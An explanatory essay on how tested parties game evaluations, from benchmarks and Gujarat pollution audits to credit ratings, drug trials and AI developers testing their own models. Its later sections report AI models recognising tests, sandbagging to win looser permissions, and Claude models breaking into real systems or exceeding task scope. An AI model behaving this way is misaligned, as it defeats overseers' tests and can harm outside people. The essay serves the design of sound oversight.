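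Five steps of preparation were enough partly because the five models differed so much in size. If two models were so close that one could overtake the other with a single step, the example would require 99 steps. Raman and colleagues found that the top models on Arena have moved closer together, so evaluators probably need more preparation now than they did two years ago.

The model also assumes that a developer's own training has the same effect as the evaluator's, which is reasonable if both use similar practice questions. But a developer that obtained the actual test questions could still gain from them after any amount of shared practice. Developers might also build models that respond unusually well to the evaluator's preparation, which would not benefit a customer who uses such a model without fine-tuning.

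### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks no longer come with training examples, and the choice of examples can greatly affect scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark then differed by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection.

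Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The evaluator uses reinforcement learning on that question to teach the model what kind of answer the benchmark requires. The model then answers each of the other test questions many times, and the evaluator rewards it for giving its most common answer. If a model gets a question right in 40% of attempts and spreads the rest over several wrong answers, this training makes the right answer more likely. But if its most common answer is wrong, the training reinforces the mistake.

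On MATH500, the result varied by less than one percentage point with the choice of the single example. Although the method trains on the test questions, it uses only one of their answers. Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of the questions, and the models scored almost the same on that half as on the other.

They then compared a mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The published scores of these versions were 27 percentage points higher on average. Most of the difference disappeared after the new preparation, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept its lead.

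Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported improvements in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. That may be right, but their preparation is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training some of the other versions had received. The original model may have caught up because it learned the same skill during the evaluation. The split-half check shows that the model didn't just memorise particular questions, but the check can't distinguish better reasoning from familiarity with mathematics tests.

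### A new test every year

Evaluators who want to track progress have a reason to keep their tests predictable. A school authority that compares this year's results with last year's needs tests on the same scale, so it tends to reuse formats and questions. If the results also determine teachers' pay, teachers can drill pupils in whatever comes up every year.

*Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) proposes paying teachers according to their pupils' ranks instead. The authority groups each pupil with pupils at other schools who started the year at the same level. At the end of the year it calculates the share of the group that the pupil outscored, and a teacher's bonus depends on the average of these shares. A pupil who outscores 70 of 100 matched pupils counts as 70%, whatever scale the test uses.

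Since only the order of the pupils matters, every test can be completely new, so teachers can't prepare pupils for a particular set of questions. Ranks can't show whether pupils are learning more than they used to, because the average rank stays the same if everybody improves. Barlevy and Neal would measure that with a separate test that has no effect on pay, so teachers would have no direct reason to distort the results.

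Matching also reduces the temptation to gamble, because matched pupils start at the same level, so no teacher begins the year behind. A weaker teacher can still expect to fall behind during the year, but has no single prize to gamble for, because the bonus depends on many comparisons and changes gradually.

*Pay by Design* reports a randomised trial in western China that compared this scheme with two simpler ones. Mathematics teachers at 216 schools competed for bonuses based on their pupils' percentile ranks, their class's average score at the end of the year, or its average gain over the year. Pupils did best under the percentile scheme. A trial in Tanzania, reported in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023), compared pay for percentile with simple bonuses for each pupil who reached set levels of proficiency. Both schemes raised test scores,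 the simple one by at least as much. The simple scheme was easier to understand and gave teachers clear targets, which may have made up for its weaker theoretical properties.

Arena already has some of these features, because users keep asking new questions and vote only on which answer is better. But it doesn't match models by their starting level, and a developer that enters several clones of one model can still win by luck.

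### What each remedy leaves open

| Remedy | Main costs | What a competitor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test under real conditions | Special equipment, less precise results | Behave differently outside the range of conditions that the test allows |
| Hide or randomly choose the questions | New questions as old ones leak, less feedback for honest competitors, a weaker incentive to learn each topic | Guess standard questions, learn from repeated scores |
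| Give everyone the same preparation | Training every model for every benchmark, access that some commercial developers don't allow | Obtain the real questions, build a model that gains unusually much from the preparation |
| Use new tests and pay by rank | Well-matched groups, a separate test to measure progress, rules that competitors may not understand | Neglect what no test covers, agree with rivals to do less |

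Secrecy and shared preparation work well together. An evaluator could publish practice questions, train every model on them, and then test the models on hidden questions. The practice would reduce the advantage of knowing the format, and hiding the test questions would stop developers from training on the answers.

Hiding the test and preparing everyone alike would not have been enough to catch Volkswagen. Even if the regulator had kept the schedule of speeds secret, the car's software could still have detected the test because the car was on rollers with its steering wheel straight. An evaluator who suspects that a competitor can detect the test, as some AI models can, also has to make the test look like ordinary use or collect evidence from ordinary use.

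## Does it matter who appoints and pays the evaluator?

Hiding a test, or making it look like ordinary use, helps only if the evaluator wants to know the truth. The company in the marketing contest does, because it loses sales if it hires the worse agency. Every design so far has relied on an evaluator like this to assign the customers, count the purchases and apply the scoring rule as announced.

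Suppose instead that each agency hires a firm to count its customers' purchases and can replace that firm next year. An agency can then raise its score by choosing a firm that counts generously, without changing its campaign. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the distortion happens after the customers have bought. Scores can rise even if no firm changes how it counts, because if nine firms are strict and one is lenient, agencies will hire the lenient one.

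Choosing the evaluator can inflate results even if every evaluator is honest. An agency that sees several evaluators' results before deciding which to publish can pick the one that is highest by chance, just as a developer can pick the highest score among identical entries on Arena.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most direct evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its heavily polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

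The system had safeguards on paper. An auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report, for example, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. This suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the readings they reported.

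Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was the 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
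- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

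| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new rules therefore prevented about 80% of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new rules. So better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop in false passes.

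About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than plants under the old rules. The size of this effect is much less certain than the change in reporting, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.4. It also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11.

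Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator enforced the limit, which gave plants slightly over it little reason to clean up even when reports were truthful. The regulator closed plants, or threatened to, in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

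### Which part of the reform mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and expected some of them not to work alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if the auditor was paid from a central pool. Without checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and keep inventing readings.

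The bonuses started a year later, which provides some evidence of their effect. In plants under the new rules, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no such jump in other plants. But auditors also learned then how the researchers measured accuracy, and several audit firms were new to the scheme, so some of the jump could be due to those changes.

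The results rule out the simple explanation that better-paid auditors can afford to be honest. Firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income whichever plant they were visiting, yet they reported more honestly only at plants where the new rules applied.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

The effect of repeat checks depends on what an auditor stands to gain and lose. Let $g$ be the auditor's gain from a false pass, $p$ the probability that a check exposes it, and $F$ the penalty. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly if

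$$pF > g.$$

Random assignment lowers $g$, because a plant can no longer reward a false pass by hiring the auditor again. But an auditor who invents readings still saves the cost of taking them, which Duflo and colleagues estimate at about 26,000 rupees per plant. If a check exposes the false pass with probability 0.2, the penalty must exceed 26,000/0.2 = 130,000 rupees, nearly three times the fee. It has to be larger still if the plant offers a bribe or the checks miss some false readings.

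| Auditor's gain from a false pass | Chance of exposure | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 rupees (saved work) | 20% | 130,000 rupees |
| 26,000 rupees (saved work) | 10% | 260,000 rupees |
| 100,000 rupees (saved work and a bribe) | 20% | 500,000 rupees |
| 100,000 rupees (saved work and a bribe) | 10% | 1,000,000 rupees |

The Gujarat scheme set no explicit penalty in its first year. In the second year, the gap between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500 rupees per audit, less than an auditor could save by making up the whole audit. Many auditors must therefore have had another reason to be honest, most likely fear of losing their licence or their place in the scheme.

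However, losing a licence is an awkward penalty because it can happen only once. Suppose it would cost an audit team 200,000 rupees. Inventing the readings for one plant saves the team 26,000, but a 0.2 chance of losing the licence costs it 40,000 on average, so it isn't worthwhile. A team that invents them for 15 plants, the most it may audit in a year, saves 390,000. It will almost certainly lose its licence, but it saves more than the licence is worth. To deter this, the regulator must either penalise each false report or catch the team after the first few.

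Severe penalties also hurt honest auditors, because pollution changes from day to day and a repeat reading may differ from a correct first one. Suppose a check contradicts 60% of false readings and 10% of honest ones. Lying then raises the chance of a penalty by only 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.1, so the penalty has to exceed 260,000 rupees. At that level, an honest auditor would lose an average of 5,200 rupees per plant to mistaken penalties, more than the 5,000 left from the fee after a 40,000-rupee audit. The Gujarat bonus reduced this problem by averaging the differences over many readings.

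### When borrowers pay for their own ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. They used to charge investors for this, but the two largest American agencies switched to charging the borrowers, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. For the four years in between, borrowers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched to charging issuers, and no different afterwards. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. The higher ratings lowered a borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving about $51,000 a year.

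Better bonds can't explain the increase, because Moody's was rating the same ones, but S&P may have become better informed. A borrower that pays an agency has a contract with it and may show it figures that aren't public. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies paid by borrowers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and that their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher borrower profits later. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings were too low because it lacked this information.

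Yet Jiang and colleagues report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. S&P seems to have favoured the customers who could pay it the most or gain the most from a higher rating. Bonsall's explanation could still hold, since weaker borrowers may also have had more to explain. Both could be true, because an agency can get better at telling good bonds from bad ones while rating all of them too generously.

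Later evidence gives more support to the conflict-of-interest explanation. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou report in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* that Moody's ratings became more favourable than S&P's after Moody's went public in 2000, especially for clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. They found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative. But borrowers paid both agencies by then, so the comparison shows the effect of revenue pressure under that system and can't show what would happen if investors paid.

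Removing a credit rating agency's reason to inflate ratings doesn't give it a reason to make them accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business but argues that banning payment by borrowers would not be enough to improve accuracy. He suggests that income from investors might help. The bonuses in Gujarat gave auditors a reason to be accurate.

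### When manufacturers pay for drug trials

Drug manufacturers often fund trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on this for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. It found that trials of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely to favour the product if its manufacturer had paid for them. If 50% of the other trials favoured the product, for example, about 64% of the manufacturer-funded ones would.

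The ratio doesn't show how much better the products looked. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* reports that 19 papers had measured this, but their results varied too much to combine.

Manufacturers might have better products to test, since they can drop weak ones before paying for a large trial. They might also run better trials, but this explanation has little support in the review, because the standard checks for bias in a trial's methods did not account for the difference. The conclusions of sponsored trials also agreed with their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other trials, which better products would not explain. Only six papers had looked at this agreement.

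*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses the first explanation by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much about Effexor, but across all the drugs in the study, a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial.

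Differences in the trials' observable features did not explain the gap, but selective publication contributed to it. A manufacturer can run every trial honestly and still produce a misleading record by leaving some unpublished. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and one manufacturer runs 14 trials comparing them, of which seven favour its drug. If it publishes those seven and only two of the others, 78% of the published trials favour its drug. Oostrom thinks registering trials in advance may help, since readers can then see which results are missing.

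The evidence from ratings and drug trials is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because nobody in either field assigned the payers at random. Oostrom's comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of payment, but a manufacturer may still choose patients or doses that suit its drug in ways the published report doesn't record.

### Who should pay if the tested party doesn't choose?

The tested party can still pay for the evaluation, as long as it can't choose the evaluator or change the fee after a bad result. Gujarat adopted this arrangement statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, plants pay a fixed fee and software assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Charging the tested party can even help, because approval thresholds for drugs deter useless products only if the firm pays for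 the trial.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. The cost includes the pollution-control equipment that plants bought but not the expense of running it.

An assigned evaluator may know less about the party it tests. This matters little for measuring smoke from a boiler, but a financial auditor has to learn a client's books. If that takes 30 days and each yearly audit takes another 10, changing auditors every year requires 40 days of work a year, while a four-year assignment requires an average of 17.5. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. The two sides then have more time to become friendly, but the client still can't dismiss the auditor.

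A party may also share less with an evaluator it didn't choose, which is the converse of Bonsall's argument about ratings. A regulator can demand access by law, but only to documents it knows exist. Even an honest auditor sees only what a plant is doing on the day of the visit. Plants in Gujarat knew their audit dates under both sets of rules, so they could have run their filters just for the visit. The colleges' unannounced checks were a better guide to ordinary operation.

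### Who checks the central body?

Letting a central body choose the evaluator gives that body the power to distort results. In Gujarat, auditors earned bonuses for matching the colleges' readings, whether or not those readings were accurate. If plants bribed the colleges, auditors would earn bonuses for copying the colleges' leniency. Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and colleges might collude in the longer run, and a two-year experiment could easily be too short to detect this.

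India's national rules for environmental audits have been in force since August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that a central agency certifies the auditors, who are assigned to projects at random. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report takes precedence, with reasons given in writing.

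This guards against a corrupt auditor but not a corrupt officer. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that the government may be biased towards companies it owns. It also predicts duplicated work, because regulators who doubt the audits may insist on inspecting everything themselves. It favours treating an audit as valid unless there is evidence of an error or a conflict of interest, and having officials review a random sample. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, officials would recheck one in five readings instead of all of them.

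The rules also leave gaps that the Gujarat reform had closed. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly, and repeat audits where the risks are greatest. The rules don't require anyone to publish the audit reports, either. Publication would let people living near a plant compare its report with what they see and smell, and they have no reason to be lenient with the plant or the regulator.

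## What follows for AI developers who test their own systems?

An AI developer usually builds the model, chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes up the results, so it is both competitor and experimenter. The plants in Gujarat, by contrast, had to let somebody else take the readings. People who need an honest answer, such as customers, regulators and anyone a dangerous model might harm, mostly see what the developer decides to publish.

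In the terms of the marketing contest, the version is the model as tested, with its instructions, its tools and the filters that block dangerous requests. The natural action is the system as people will use it. The two can differ for good reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 without the filters that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Such a test shows what the model could do for someone who got round the filters, but not what an ordinary customer gets. The difference misleads people only if they don't know about it, as happened when Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 on Arena.

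### Capable on one test, harmless on the next

Developers want high scores on performance tests because high scores attract customers. They would rather find nothing on safety tests, since a bad result can delay a release. Both tests often measure the same skill. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws is worth more to a customer but is also more dangerous if a criminal uses it.

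A developer can make its model look capable in advertising and safe in a safety report without publishing a false number. Suppose a model solves a difficult hacking task in 10% of attempts. If the test counts the task as solved when any of 20 attempts succeeds, the model passes with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88$, compared with 0.10 for a single attempt. The developer could put the first figure in its advertising and the second in its safety report. To prevent this, an evaluator can fix the number of attempts, the tools and the computing time in advance, and give the model at least as much help in the safety test as it had in the advertised one.

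Many of the remedies for contests carry over, though they do different work in the two kinds of test.

| Remedy | Performance test | Safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the questions | The developer can't train the model on the answers | The developer can't train the model to behave well only in known scenarios |
| Prepare every model alike | Familiarity with the format counts for less | The evaluator trains the model on the dangerous task first, so a low score is less likely to reflect lack of practice |
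| Register every test and variant in advance | Readers know how many tries the best score took | Readers know which tests the developer ran and didn't report |
| Repeat some tests without warning | Catches invented or lucky scores | Catches misbehaviour that the developer missed or left out |
| Choose the winner by lottery | Removes the reason to gamble | No use, because a lottery would sometimes release the more dangerous model |

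### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic is a well-documented case because it publishes long reports on the dangers of its own models and has let outsiders review them. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argues in steps that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that they pursue aims their developer didn't intend. It considers strong hidden capabilities unlikely, expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks severe unnoticed misalignment very unlikely. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review of this argument written by Claude, the system under assessment.

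According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), credits the company with disclosing such failures voluntarily, but notes that its trust, which is meant to oversee the company's mission, could have requested an outside review and had not.

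In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's misalignment argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic commented, but none of their conclusions.

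Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less trust in the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

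The second doubt concerns the power of the test. Suppose a method returns "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially put the chance of high risk at 10% should still put it at 7.6% after a "low risk" result. The result is probably correct, but it has added very little to what that person already believed. And if the main reason for confidence is that the models are too weak to do much harm, that reason will weaken with each stronger model.

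METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's previous report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerned how far models could take over research, accepted the conclusion but not the evidence for it. Claude had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer measure progress, and Anthropic's finding depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They knew the models well, but they worked for the company that stood to gain from a reassuring answer.

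### Evaluators inside the company

Since October 2026, METR has had much better access to Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR evaluators now have access comparable to an Anthropic employee's and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

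Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for showing evidence to outside evaluators, who then publish their reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. It also says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

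The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal, and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

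The list of missing evidence is useful because a developer's silence alone is hard to interpret. If developers could publish everything without harming their business, readers could treat silence as bad news, since a developer with good results would publish them. But a developer with good results may also keep quiet to protect trade secrets. When METR says that Anthropic removed evidence that mattered, readers at least know where the public case is incomplete, but they have to take METR's word for what the evidence shows.

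SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks AI developers shouldn't test their own systems. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

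The most serious problem is that METR can't do this work without access, which the company it evaluates can withdraw. That may give METR an incentive to please the company. In its reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's methods and questioned its threshold, which is evidence that it doesn't simply repeat what Anthropic wants to hear. But METR agreed in every review that the risk was low, so the reviews don't show what would happen if its conclusion threatened a profitable release.

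Outside evaluators can also make a company look harder at its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which Anthropic found only while collecting material to share with METR.

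### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often differ from ordinary requests. If the model then behaves better during tests than in ordinary use, the results can mislead the developer as well as the public.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of real situations of some kind, recognises a share $q$ of tests, and never misbehaves in a test that it recognises. The test then measures

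$$(1-q)\,m$$

instead of $m$. With $m = 1\%$ and $q = 90\%$, the measured rate is 0.1%. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once needs about 3,000 tests instead of 300. If the model recognises every test, no number is enough.

$q$ is also hard to estimate. Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing this down. In a review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that test recognition might be weakening the company's alignment tests, and pointed to misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

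Signs that a model recognises a test don't show how much its behaviour changes. Developers can measure the change by giving the model the same task twice, once presented as a test and once as ordinary work. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, repairing code and giving citations. The test wording made the model's reasoning longer by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than a thousand, but did little to improve its accuracy. In the coding tasks, the model put its answers in the right format more often with the test wording, but it didn't get more of the repairs right.

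This is only weak evidence about recognition. The test wording instructed the model to show its work, while the ordinary wording instructed it to give only the answer, so some of the extra length came from following instructions. The study also measured mostly style and accuracy, and a small model's arithmetic is weak evidence of whether a leading model would hide a dangerous skill. The most useful result for safety may be that the model made fewer confident mistakes when the prompt praised caution instead of competence. An evaluator can therefore change the kind of errors a model makes with a few words.

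A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In AISI's test, where the internet connection was deliberate, Anthropic counts nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations. Perhaps a model is more careful when it thinks somebody is judging its conduct than when it thinks nothing is real. If so, an evaluator can't assume that a model that recognises a test will always look safer than it is.

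### Hiding an ability is easier than faking one

If a model's behaviour depends on the test's consequences, the model is also a player in the game. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study this game in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Their designer knows neither a model's capabilities nor its goals. They need to assume only that a model's choices are consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a goal, not that models want things as people do.

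Their theory starts from the fact that a model can deliberately fail problems it could solve, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but can't fake an ability it lacks. A model's type $t$ consists of its aims and abilities, and $C(t)$ is the set of types it can pass itself off as. This set may include types less capable than $t$, but not more capable ones.

The designer tests the model, then sets its permissions or rewards according to the result, and then the model acts. The model can therefore deviate twice, by underperforming in the test and by misusing the permissions that this brings. The designer's rules work only if, for every type $t$ and every $\hat t$ in $C(t)$,

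$$U_t(\text{honest test, intended action}) \;\ge\; U_t(\text{test result of } \hat t,\ \text{best action for itself}),$$

where $U_t$ is the model's expected payoff. Bergemann and colleagues call the two halves of this condition honesty and obedience. They prove that the revelation principle still holds here, as long as the rules ask each type only for actions it can carry out.

Suppose a model buys supplies, and the right amount to spend on each task is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Only the model knows the right amount, and it wants to overspend by a fixed sum. The developer can set a spending limit. If the harm grows with the square of the gap between what the model spends and the right amount, the best limit is $100 minus that fixed sum, so it is $90 for a model that wants to overspend by $10 and $70 for one that wants to overspend by $30.

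- If the stronger model is the one with the smaller bias, an honest test earns it the limit of $90, and it has no reason to fail on purpose. The weaker model would also like $90 but can't pass the test. The developer does as well as if it had known everything from the start.
- If the stronger model has the larger bias, an honest test earns it $70 and a deliberate failure $90, so it fails. Bergemann and colleagues show that in such cases the designer can do no better than give every model the same permissions. If the two models are equally likely, the best single limit is about $78.

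Testing abilities helps to screen out misaligned models if more capable models are better aligned, but not if they are worse aligned, which is the case that worries people most. Developers often tie safeguards to test results. If a low score on a test of dangerous skills leads to fewer restrictions, a model with hidden aims has a reason to score low. Its developer also wants a low score, so it has little reason to ask whether the model was trying.

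The asymmetry fits tests of dangerous skills better than ordinary benchmarks. Bergemann and colleagues' theoretical model rules out appearing more capable than one is, but a developer can make an AI model appear so by training it on the test questions.

Bergemann and colleagues are more optimistic about designers who can also use rewards. The company in the marketing contest had no payments to offer, but a reward in AI training is only a number, so the designer can make it as large as they like without spending money. If several models have different beliefs about one another, the designer can in theory bring about any outcome by scoring each model on what it reports about the others. Bergemann and colleagues present this as a benchmark, since nobody knows whether current models have such beliefs. The method also works only if a model's aims respond to the rewards the designer sets.

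Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the theory to long-term relationships, in which a model's current behaviour can determine its later permissions. The prospect of more freedom can give a model a reason to behave well, but it can also give it a reason to behave well only until it gets that freedom. Tian separates verification, which limits what a model can claim about itself, from monitoring, which produces evidence of what it does. Better monitoring gives the designer more options, but it may be best for the designer to withhold some of the evidence.

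### The rules on outside auditors

Outside checks have so far depended largely on developers' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says companies pledged in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge doesn't by itself settle what the auditors or evaluators may examine or publish.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models that could pose risks on a large scale to evaluate those models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers may run these evaluations themselves, although a voluntary code of practice calls for independent evaluators in many cases. The EU's AI Office can also evaluate a model, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to do so.

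The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has set conditions for its members' work that cover access, pay and when someone with a conflict of interest has to step aside.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Does it cover the deployed version? | Are all results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company, which pledges to find an evaluator to work with | The pledge alone doesn't settle this | The pledge alone doesn't settle this | The pledge alone doesn't settle this |
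| EU AI Act | The developer, unless the authorities step in | The developer, for its own evaluations | Yes for the model, less clearly for every product built on it | No, much of the evidence goes only to the authorities |
| AI Evaluator Forum | The developer, if the evaluator accepts the terms | Whoever the contract names, within the Forum's conditions | Only if the developer gives enough access | Only if the contract allows it |
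| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Evaluators can examine internal systems as well as released ones | No, Anthropic can remove sensitive findings |

In every row, the developer normally chooses who evaluates it. Standards for evaluators can't fix this alone, because a developer that dislikes the terms can hire somebody less strict. A central body could collect fixed fees and assign evaluators, as in Gujarat, but it would need enough qualified evaluators. Many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the companies or have friends there, so strict recusal rules would leave even fewer to choose from.

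The rules also have to specify when testing should happen. A test at public release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while the developer is using it internally. METR (2026) prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to tests of one model at its release. It piloted this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and describes the pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator that applies the same standard to all four companies can also notice when one discloses less than the others.

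### Why developers should still test their own models

No outside evaluator could replace the developer's own tests. A developer can examine a model during training, when it is still easy to change course, and knows what the training rewarded. It can also work on a scale that outsiders can't. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At one minute per transcript, six full-time evaluators would have needed almost 13 years to do that review.

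That case also supports the other side, because an earlier search by the same company had missed an incident, and the wider search relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models. Outsiders could check such a search without repeating it. They could plant known cases of misbehaviour among the transcripts and count how many the search finds, or read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as harmless. If a search missed 20 of 100 planted cases, everybody would know roughly how far to trust it.

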